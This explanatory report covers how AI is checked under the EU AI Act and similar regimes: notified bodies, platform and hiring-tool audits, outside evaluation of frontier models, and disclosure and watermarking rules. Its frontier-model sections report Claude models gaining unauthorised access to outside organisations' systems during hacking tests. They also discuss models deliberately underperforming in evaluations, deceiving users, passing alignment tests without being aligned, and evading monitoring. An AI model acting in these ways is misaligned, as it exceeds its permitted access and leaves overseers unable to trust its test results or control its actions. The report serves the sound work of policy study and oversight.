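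Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Notification* that a testing organisation becomes a notified body when a national authority has verified its competence and told the Commission and the other member states. It must be independent of the provider and the provider's competitors, and it may not sell advice on the systems it assesses. It also needs permanent access to staff who understand the relevant types of AI, and such people are in demand elsewhere.

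Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reported that in 2025 some member states were behind in appointing the authorities that designate notified bodies. Recital 2 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) later listed such delays among the reasons for the Omnibus.

The Omnibus tries to speed up designation by letting an organisation apply once under both the AI Act and a product law, where the product law provides for this. It also temporarily lets bodies that already assess products such as medical devices assess the AI in them. According to Recital 18, this power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, and the bodies must apply for full designation by 28 January 2028. The duties for AI in products don't begin until August 2028, so the temporary power will mainly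 help manufacturers that want an early assessment.

*Article 35* requires the European Commission to publish a list of notified bodies and the work each may do. The total number of bodies will matter less than how many can assess a given technology, since ten that specialise in medical imaging would be of little use to a company selling facial recognition.

### Audits of the largest online platforms

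Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, already requires services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo an independent audit every year. The platform chooses and pays the auditor, and must give it access to the relevant data and premises. The auditor may not have sold the platform related services in the previous 12 months, and may not accept a fee that depends on the result.

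Large accounting and consulting firms won much of the early audit work. In the first round, EY audited Google and Meta, KPMG audited TikTok, and FTI Consulting audited X. Before those audit reports came out, *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, 2024) warned that traditional auditors might turn the audits into standardised procedures and crowd out more ambitious technical tests.

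The platforms published the first reports in late 2024. Each report gives an overall opinion ("positive", "positive with comments" or "negative") and a conclusion for every duty. One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. A platform that fails on a minor reporting duty can get the same overall opinion as one that ignores illegal content, so readers have to look at the individual conclusions.

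Some duties are also much easier to audit than others. An auditor can check whether a platform offers a way to report illegal posts, but there is no agreed measure for judging whether it has properly assessed its effect on elections or teenagers' mental health. Under the Commission's rules for these audits, the platform supplies the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance. An auditor who adopts them without question mostly learns whether the company meets its own targets.

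A platform that gets anything less than a positive opinion has a month to explain how it will respond to the auditor's recommendations. The audit itself carries no penalty. The Commission's first fine under the law, €120 million for X in December 2025, came from an investigation it had opened two years earlier. The Commission published its preliminary findings in July 2024, before the first audit reports appeared. Audits may give the Commission useful leads, but this case did not depend on them.

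These audits now also matter for the AI Act. When an AI system is part of a very large platform or search engine, recital 32 of the Omnibus makes the platform's risk assessments and audits the "first point of entry" for assessing the system. The AI Office can still investigate independently, but if it relies heavily on the audits, its assessments will have the same weaknesses.

### New York's audits of hiring tools

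New York City's Local Law 144 covers the same kind of product as the Lyon firm's. Since July 2023, employers there may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool in advance. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity. An impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.24 ÷ 0.30 = 0.8. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it would risk a discrimination claim.

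For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students look for the required material from 391 employers, much as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3%).

These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. The law applies only when a tool largely determines a decision or replaces human judgment, and each employer decides whether its own tool qualifies. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company with no audit on its website uses no such tool, has concluded that its tool is exempt, or is ignoring the law.

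Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. These audits are poor evidence that hiring tools in general are fair, because employers with worse results had good reason to decide that the law did not apply to them.

The city's rules also let an employer rely on figures pooled from several companies, if it has contributed its own data or has not yet used the tool. Suppose a large retailer's tool selects 300 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 1. At a small retailer, the same tool selects 60 of 200 men and 30 of 200 women, a ratio of 0.5. Across both companies, the tool selects 360 of 1,200 men and 330 of 1,200 women, a ratio of 0.92. The small retailer could publish the pooled figure even though the tool selects its female applicants at half the rate of its male applicants.

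Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and found that auditors struggled to get data from employers and software vendors. Auditors also disagreed widely about who counted as a legitimate auditor.

The New York State Comptroller later audited the city's enforcement of the law. The audit, *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), found that the responsible department had received only two complaints in about two years. When auditors called the city's hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls did not reach the right place. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases.

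The last comparison is the most informative because both teams looked at the same companies. It suggests that the small number of known violations reflects the city's search methods more than employers' behavior. Waiting for complaints was unlikely to work well because rejected applicants rarely know that software made the decision.

### What makes an audit informative

The four types of check differ in ways that affect how much anyone can learn from them.

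| | Internal control | Notified body | Digital Services Act audit | New York bias audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the checker | The provider checks itself | The provider | The platform | The employer or vendor |
| Access | Everything | Documents, data and tests; the model as a last resort | Data and premises | Selection figures or test data |
| Criteria | Articles 9 to 15, with the provider's thresholds | Articles 9 to 15 | Legal duties, partly with the platform's benchmarks | Impact ratios, with no pass mark |
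| What the public sees | CE mark and database entry | The same, plus the body's number on the mark | Report without confidential parts | Summary of the ratios |
| Effect of a bad result | Provider must fix the system before sale | No certificate | Platform must respond within a month | None under this law |

An audit depends first on access, because an auditor who sees only summary figures can check little more than the arithmetic. Of the outside reviewers, notified bodies have the strongest position, since they can demand new tests and refuse a certificate if the provider will not cooperate. New York's auditors depend on what employers and vendors agree to share.

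Clear criteria let two auditors reach the same conclusion about the same system, but they can also be too narrow. New York's ratios are easy to compare, yet they don't measure whether a tool picks good employees or treats disabled applicants fairly. The AI Act covers far more issues with far fewer measurable criteria, which is why the missing standards matter so much.

An auditor who depends on a client for next year's contract has a financial reason to be lenient, even if the law forbids other ties between them. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the AI Act for entrusting assessments to private bodies that have contracts with the companies they assess.

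The AI Act and the Digital Services Act both let companies choose who audits them, and an experiment from another field shows how much this can matter. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied pollution audits of industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants usually chose and paid their auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had others recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied with the limit, and the plants cut their pollution. AI audits involve more judgment than smokestack readings, so the effect may differ in size.

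Researchers could compare the platform audits because the reports are public, apart from confidential passages. A notified body sends its audit reports to the provider, so researchers will not be able to make the same comparison for biometric systems. Publishing the full reports could expose trade secrets or security weaknesses, but publishing a summary of the tests and their results would avoid most of that risk.

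Finally, someone has to act on a bad audit result, and someone outside the company has to be able to challenge its decision that it doesn't need an audit. In practice, New York had neither. As written, the AI Act does better, because authorities can use its register of claimed exemptions to identify companies to question.

### The case for letting providers check themselves

Recital 125 of the AI Act gives a practical reason for relying on providers to check their own systems. Certifiers have long experience with product safety but little with risks such as discrimination, so legislators limited their role "at least in an initial phase". An inexperienced certifier could do harm by approving a flawed system, because customers would trust the certificate. The provider's engineers know the system better and can fix a problem as soon as they find it.

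Cost is another, weaker argument. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that verification would cost €3,000 to €7,500 for a high-risk system worth about €170,000, or roughly 2% to 4% of its value. Those estimates predate the final law and the standards, and the cost could be much higher for a small firm that changes its product often. Delays could cost firms more than the fee, because notified bodies could not plausibly keep up if every hiring, education and credit-scoring system needed a certificate by December 2027.

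Self-assessment can work when the company expects someone to check. The Lyon firm must keep a detailed file and sign a declaration that exposes it to penalties if the file is wrong. It has a strong reason to be honest if national authorities regularly ask for such files and retest some of the programs, but much less reason if they wait for complaints, as New York did. Random inspections would cost far less than certifying every system and would let authorities estimate how often providers' self-assessments are wrong.

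The Commission would need that estimate to decide whether to change the system. Article 43 lets it extend assessment by notified bodies to hiring, education and the other Annex III uses without a new law. Before doing so, it must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity to take over.

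## Who examines frontier models from outside the company?

The AI Act does not require an independent audit of any general-purpose model, however capable, and no authority has to approve a model before release. The model behind ChatGPT therefore does not need a certificate from a notified body, although a camera system that reads shoppers' emotions may need one.

Article 55 makes the provider responsible for examining its own systemic-risk model. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do something dangerous. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Recital 114 mentions outside testers only as an option. The Commission can evaluate a model itself but is not required to do so before release.

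Outsiders therefore examine frontier models mostly because a company has signed the Code of Practice or has invited them in.

### From framework to Model Report

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) sets out a procedure for meeting Article 55 that the model's provider runs itself. The provider starts with a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it manages risk across its models. It must complete the framework at least two weeks before it releases the model. In the framework, the provider sets points during development, such as an amount of training compute, at which it runs quick tests, and forecasts when it will have a model that reaches the next level of risk.

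The company then identifies the risks of the particular model. It must always consider four:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents: the model could make such weapons much easier to obtain or more destructive.
- Loss of control: people could become unable to reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
- Cyber offence: the model could enable sophisticated attacks on a large scale.
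- Harmful manipulation: someone could use the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

It must also look for other systemic risks, for example to infrastructure or democratic elections, and describe how each harm could come about.

Testers who evaluate a model need to be at least as good at drawing out its abilities as the attackers the company is worried about, and they must guard against the model deliberately underperforming. They may need a version with few or no safeguards, because a model that refuses to discuss viruses may still be able to explain how to make one. The Code gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations.

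To decide whether a risk is acceptable, the company defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. One tier might cover models that help trained biologists, and the next might cover models that let a beginner produce a dangerous virus. The company's framework describes the safeguards for each tier. The company must also leave a safety margin, since its tests may have missed something and the model may improve after release. If the risk is unacceptable, the company cannot go ahead until it has added safeguards and repeated the assessment.

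The company defines the tiers, places its model in one of them and judges whether its safeguards are good enough, and no outsider has to agree with these decisions.

Finally, the company explains its decision to the AI Office in a Model Report. The report includes the evaluation results, at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the conditions under which the company's reasoning would no longer hold. The AI Office gets the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them, while the public sees a summary at most. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send a shorter interim report by then and the full one up to 15 business days later, when customers may already be using the model.

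### When the Code requires outside evaluators

Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires signatories to have independent external evaluators, as well as their own staff, test the model. These evaluators may not depend on the company financially or operationally, and must reach their conclusions free from its control. The company must give them adequate time, information and access to the model.

A company can do without outside evaluators if it searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still finds nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and justify their absence in its Model Report.

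The other exception, in Appendix 2.2, is for a "similarly safe or safer model". Suppose a company releases a large model after a full assessment with outside evaluators, then releases a smaller version that scores no higher on tests of general ability and hacking. If the company foresees no new way for the smaller model to contribute to a major cyberattack, and knows of no other difference that would materially raise the risk, it can skip the outside evaluation of cyber risk. The company makes this comparison separately for each risk.

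The exemption spares scarce evaluators from repeatedly testing minor variants. It works less well for some risks, such as loss of control, which depends on a model's tendencies as well as its abilities. A smaller model could score lower on every benchmark yet deceive its users more often. The Code rules out the exemption if the company knows of such a difference, but it might take an outside evaluator to discover it.

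Models on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 can also serve as the safe point of comparison, even if no outsider ever evaluated them. This gap matters less over time because fewer new frontier models are as weak as those of mid-2025.

After release, signatories must also give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards. Models that qualify as similarly safe are exempt from this requirement too.

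All these evaluators test models, but Measure 8.1 leaves it largely to internal auditors to check whether the company follows its own framework. Someone such as the head of internal audit must tell the board, or another independent body, whether the company's risk management is adequate. The Code calls for external assurance only "as appropriate", so a company can conclude that it doesn't need an independent auditor.

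### Who signed the Code

By the time the duties for models began in August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the whole Code, as had Aleph Alpha, Cohere, IBM and some smaller companies. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, not those on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba also did not sign.

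The rule on outside evaluators is in the Code, not the Act, so Meta could argue that good internal testing is enough to comply with Article 55.

A company that refuses to sign may still accept some outside scrutiny. Meta, for example, took part with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally.

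### Evaluators inside the companies

Some companies now allow more access than the Code requires. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. Six METR staff have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about its release and talk to the people making those decisions. An evaluator who receives a finished model for 20 days can do almost none of this.

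Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require redactions, according to Boero (2026) in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. METR can disclose that Anthropic has redacted something and whether its findings depend significantly on the missing material. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is known for testing whether models deceive people, while Transluce and Goodfire build tools for studying how models work internally.

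| Arrangement | Is it compulsory? | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, before release | For signatories, with two exceptions | The model and the information needed to test it | Confidentiality agreements |
| Code, after release | For signatories, except for similarly safe models | The model, including versions with few safeguards | Company can normally delay publication by up to 30 business days |
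| METR at Anthropic | No | Similar to an employee's | No veto, but Anthropic can redact |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | No | Within an agreed scope | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

An early case showed how much redaction rights can matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

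In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as Anthropic's report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Readers would not have learned of this doubt from Anthropic's own report, though they can't fully weigh the evidence for it.

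### METR's review of a safety argument

Anthropic's August 2026 report covered models up to 15 July, including one the company had no plans to release. In the report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

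Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that Anthropic's models probably cannot do much harm covertly, and that severe misalignment the company has failed to notice is very unlikely. It also argues that if a model did try to cause a catastrophe, monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent it in most of the scenarios the report considers. The report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, but this is not an independent check because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

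Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, considered whether the risk was low and whether the company had shown that it was. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited and much less because of the alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

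A finding that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited may be right today, but it provides little reassurance about next year's models, which will be more capable.

The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company could have vetoed it but made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions while Anthropic checked the text.

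METR (2026) had earlier reached a similarly mixed conclusion about the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report. It agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR criticised the small sample and the framing of the questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests, persuaded it.

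If both reviews had given only a pass or fail, Anthropic would have passed twice, and the public would have missed the most useful finding, that the company's arguments were weak. An audit of a company's safety argument should therefore give separate verdicts on the conclusion and on the evidence for it.

Outside review can also help before the reviewer reaches a conclusion. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during hacking tests. The company had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. While gathering transcripts for METR in August, it noticed that its search had missed a set, which contained a fourth incident, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases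 as serious.

### Should independent audits be compulsory?

The best argument for a legal requirement is that companies can withdraw voluntary access. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too closely tied to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors if it dislikes their findings.

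A voluntary system also misses companies that opt out, and these may be the ones that most need scrutiny. Illinois already requires audits, but the EU does not.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies rarely make standardised safety claims that someone could check, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A good score on an alignment test may only mean that the model learned to pass such tests during training. If evaluators base their conclusions on confidential evidence, other researchers cannot learn from their reasoning or develop better standards. Anthropic's redactions in November are an example.

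Cotra's objection applies mainly to audits of whether a model is safe. Auditors can already check many facts about how a company behaves. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) proposes that an outside reviewer assess whether a company follows its own framework. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) goes further and proposes four levels of assurance, from time-limited audits to continuous verification that would remain reliable even if the company tried to deceive the auditor.

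#### Are there enough evaluators?

The experts who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. If ten providers each released three models a year, and each model needed a separate outside evaluation for each of the four specified risks, there would be 120 evaluations a year. A team that takes 20 business days per evaluation can complete about 12 a year, so the work would occupy about ten teams.

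The industry could afford ten teams, but the staff would be hard to find. A specialist in dangerous viruses can't replace someone who knows how models conceal their abilities. Companies also tend to release competing models at about the same time, so the work would come in bursts. Embedded teams would need even more people, with six evaluators at each of ten companies adding up to 60.

Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. A legal requirement could speed up investment by guaranteeing demand, but if it came too early, it might mostly benefit large firms with little experience of frontier models.

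#### Who should choose and pay them?

Anthropic's rules bar evaluators from owning shares in the company they evaluate or depending on it financially, but the boundaries are unclear. Accenture, for example, advises businesses on using AI and has had a commercial partnership with Anthropic since December 2025. A firm of Accenture's size does not need one partner to survive, but the team that handles the partnership might have reason to avoid offending Anthropic.

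METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with similarly close ties to a client would have to step aside. The field is so small that a strict ban on these ties would exclude many of the people who understand the models best. Disclosure and a rule against assessing a close friend's work would be more practical for now.

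If the AI Office assigned the evaluators and paid them from a fund that all large providers contribute to, that would deal with the financial conflict. The pollution auditors in Gujarat reported much more honestly after researchers made a similar change. The Code instead lets the provider choose its own evaluators, as long as they are qualified and independent.

#### What should stay secret?

Some secrecy is justified. Publishing a more efficient training method, for example, could help competitors build dangerous models sooner. But the same information can be essential for judging whether a company's safety claims are true.

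The AI Office already receives unredacted Model Reports and must keep them confidential, so it could receive full audit reports on the same terms while the public gets a redacted version. This would help only if the Office has enough experts to read them. In July 2025 the Code's drafters recommended expanding the Office's AI safety unit to 100 people and paying technical staff more than government normally does.

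#### A narrower requirement

The EU has good reason to start with a compulsory audit of facts. An independent auditor could check whether a company ran the tests it reported, whether its safeguards were switched on and whether it followed its framework. An auditor would not need a theory of misalignment to find, for example, that Anthropic had left its bioweapon filters off for contractors' conversations with its models for 11 months. The company disclosed this in its August report, according to The Next Web.

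It is too early to set a pass mark for whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Independent experts should still give a reasoned opinion on the question, as METR does, and the AI Office should see the evidence behind that opinion.

The Code lets each signatory define its own risk tiers, so a company could pass the factual audit by following a weak framework. The AI Office would have to challenge lenient tiers itself, which would be easier if it compared several companies' frameworks.

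## What must be disclosed, and to whom?

The AI Act gives different people different information about the same model. Shoppers learn that a chatbot is answering them. A company that builds a product on the model gets technical documentation, and the AI Office can read safety evidence that the public may never see.

### People who talk to AI or see what it makes

Article 50 requires providers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI and to mark the content their systems generate. Deployers must label deepfakes and some AI-written texts, and must tell people when a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric traits. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small and medium-sized companies, whichever is lower). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*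 (2026) explain how it interprets each duty.

By the start of a conversation, people must learn that they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. The Commission reads that exception narrowly. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, it could cover a coding assistant for professional developers, but the public's general awareness that AI exists is not enough. Neither a notice in the terms and conditions nor a vague label such as "assist" counts as disclosure. AI agents must also disclose whom they represent. If a customer's agent phones the supermarket about a refund, the employee who answers should learn that the caller is an AI and which customer it represents.

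A supermarket that uses cameras to infer shoppers' emotions must tell shoppers it is doing so by the time they first come into view, for instance with a sign at the entrance.

#### Deepfakes and AI-written news

Under the Act, a deepfake is an AI-generated or AI-altered image, recording or video that resembles real people, places, objects or events and would falsely seem authentic. The maker's intentions don't matter. A company that uses AI to make an actor look 30 years younger in an advertisement has to disclose it, but a video of a dragon landing on a supermarket's roof does not need a label. For films, satire and other creative works, a discreet disclosure that does not spoil the work is enough.

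Deployers must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public about matters such as politics, health or consumer safety. They can leave out the label if a competent person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Correcting the grammar is not enough. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) notes that companies following the EU's voluntary code on marking must document their review process, but not each review. An inspector could therefore confirm that a news site has a review procedure without being able to tell whether anyone followed it for a particular article.

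The EU offers three optional icons: one for fully AI-generated content, one for content that AI has modified, and a basic one that leads to further details. User tests in several member states found that icons with a word such as "modified" were clearer and easier to notice, according to Freshfields.

Article 50 does not require labels from people who make deepfakes for purely personal, non-professional reasons, or from platforms that only pass on other people's content. The European Commission encourages platforms to preserve the marks, but a platform that removes them does not break the AI Act. The largest platforms may still have to deal with deepfakes as a risk under the Digital Services Act.

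#### Hidden marks

Providers must mark AI-generated images, audio, video and text so that software can recognise them, whether or not the content is deceptive. Systems that were on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. The duty doesn't cover source code or messages that only machines read. If an AI agent writes and sends a letter, the letter needs a mark, but the agent's reasoning and its clicks in a web browser do not, so the marks don't help people trace what the agent did.

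*Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a voluntary way to comply, which the Commission and the AI Board have accepted as adequate. For images, audio and video, it normally requires two layers of marking. The first is metadata, information stored in the file alongside the picture or sound, with a digital signature that reveals tampering. The media-standards body IPTC (2026) notes that only one technology, C2PA, meets the code's criteria for this layer. Metadata is easy to lose, for example when someone takes a screenshot, so the second layer is an imperceptible watermark, a pattern in the content that software can detect.

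Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens (about 150 words). One common method uses a secret key to split the possible next tokens in half and makes the model favour one half. An ordinary 200-token text would contain about 100 favoured tokens. A count of 130 is convincing evidence of a watermark, because fewer than one ordinary text in 50,000 would reach it by chance. In a 40-token text, the same share is 26 favoured tokens, which about one ordinary text in 25 would reach by chance. Rewriting a marked text also weakens the pattern.

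Providers that sign the marking code must offer a tool that detects their marks, normally for free. They may restrict text detection to verified users, such as journalists and researchers, because its results are less reliable. By 2 February 2027 they must also make their watermark detectors work together. Until then, someone with an image of unknown origin may have to try one company's detector after another.

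A mark is good evidence that AI made or altered the content, but the absence of one proves little, because a person may have made the content, someone may have stripped the mark, or the developer may never have added one. Bontcheva and colleagues considered tools that recognise AI content without relying on marks too immature to meet the Act's requirements.

According to the European Commission, 103 organisations had signed the marking code's section for providers by 18 November 2026. They include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Meta, which had refused to sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose models. Amazon, Midjourney and xAI were not on the list, so they must show that their own methods are adequate.

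### People affected by an AI-assisted decision

Deployers that use an Annex III system to make or help make decisions about people must tell those people that they are using it. The supermarket must tell applicants that it uses the Lyon firm's program. An employer must also inform its workers and their representatives before it starts using a high-risk system at work.

Article 86 gives a rejected applicant the right to a clear explanation of the program's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes have harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Telling an applicant only that the program ranked them 140th would hardly be enough. A more useful answer might be that the program gave heavy weight to recent retail experience and that a recruiter read only the top 50 applications. The applicant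 could then argue that the program disadvantages people who took time off to raise children.

Trade secrets may limit these explanations. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on a similar conflict under data protection law in 2025, after an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer had a right to understand how the system had used their data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. If the credit-scoring company claimed trade secrecy, it had to show the information to a regulator or court, which would decide how much the customer could see.

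Public bodies and some other deployers must assess a system's impact on fundamental rights. They describe how and how often they will use the system, whom it will affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it and how people can complain. They send the results to the market surveillance authority, not to the people affected.

The EU database will give the public a partial view of high-risk systems. Providers of Annex III systems must enter details including the system's purpose, a short description of its data and logic, and the countries where it is available. Public authorities must also register their use of such systems, with a summary of the impact assessment. Private deployers don't have to register, so an applicant could look up the Lyon firm's program but couldn't find out which supermarkets use it. The public cannot see the entries for police, migration and border control systems.

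Most people will probably not benefit from these rights and duties before December 2027, when the rules for Annex III systems start.

### Companies that build on a model

Under Article 53, providers of general-purpose models must give companies that build on those models enough information to understand the models' abilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties. Annex XII sets the minimum, which includes the model's intended tasks, architecture, number of parameters and licence, and the type and origin of its training data. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the models pose systemic risk.

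Signatories of the *Code of Practice* must publish contact details for requests. If a company needs more than the standard documentation, signatories must answer within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances. The Lyon firm, for example, could ask how well the model handles CVs in French. The provider only has to supply what a company needs to use the model and comply with the Act, and can still protect its trade secrets. Meta and xAI did not sign the Code's transparency chapter, so they must comply with Article 53 but not the 14-day limit.

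### The AI Office

The Code includes a Model Documentation Form, which shows whether each item is intended for companies that build on the model, the AI Office or national authorities. The AI Office receives information from the form only on request. It must state its legal basis and purpose, and ask only for the items it strictly needs. These can include details that customers normally don't get, such as how the provider trained the model and how much computation and energy the training took.

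By contrast, signatories must send the AI Office their unredacted Model Reports by the model's release, without waiting for a request. A company that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith may take an extra 15 business days if it first sends an interim report. That report must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable, what would undermine that conclusion and whether the model changes the wider risk landscape. It need not include full test results, so the AI Office may have to rely on the company's reasoning for three weeks before it sees most of the evidence.

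A company must normally update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. Each report also outlines how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months and how the model's abilities may change. The AI Office could learn of risks from this outline before the next release, but competitors would also find it useful.

### The general public

Every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of the content it used for training, even if the model is open-source. Under the Commission's July 2025 template, providers name the large public datasets they used and list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content. They can describe licensed and other private data in more general terms. A large newspaper could probably tell from the list that its website was scraped, but not which articles the provider used. A photographer's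 small website might not be listed even if it was scraped.

Under Measure 10.2 of the Code, signatories publish summaries of their safety frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. A summary of a Model Report must still describe the risk assessment's results and the safeguards at a high level. Signatories don't have to publish this summary for a model that qualifies as at least as safe as, or similarly safe to, an earlier model.

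The table shows what each recipient would see of one frontier model whose provider has signed both codes.

| Recipient | Information | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| A person using a chatbot built on the model | Notice that they are dealing with AI | By the start of the conversation |
| A person looking at an image from the model | Hidden marks that a free tool can detect; a visible label if a deployer uses the image as a deepfake | Marks at any time; label at first sight |
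| A job applicant whom a program built on the model has ranked | Notice that the employer uses the program; an explanation of its role on request | Probably from December 2027 |
| The firm that makes the hiring program | Technical documentation, including the model's size and the origin of its data | Further answers within 14 days |
| The AI Office | Full Model Report; other technical details on request | By release, or up to 15 business days later for the full report |
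| The public | Summary of training content; summaries of the framework and Model Report if necessary | Training summary by release |

### How much do companies disclose?

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores AI developers on 100 indicators, such as whether a company discloses its model's size. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged 41 points, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, and the other 12 averaged about 36. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, although both let anyone download their models. Midjourney and xAI came last with 14 each and, according to Stanford HAI, disclosed nothing about their training data, their models' risks or their efforts to reduce them.

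The researchers made several indicators more demanding in 2025, so the lower average does not necessarily mean that companies became more secretive. But only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. The researchers gathered the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic and Mistral, and used an AI agent to look for material they had missed. The Index measures what a company makes public and does not assess whether its models are safe or its statements are true.

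Rishi Bommasani, the contact author of *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), was also vice-chair of the group that drafted the transparency chapter of the EU's Code.

The scores in Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) are a baseline for the AI Act. They can't show its effects, because the models covered, among them OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, came out before the duties for new models began in August 2025. Their providers have until August 2027 to comply.

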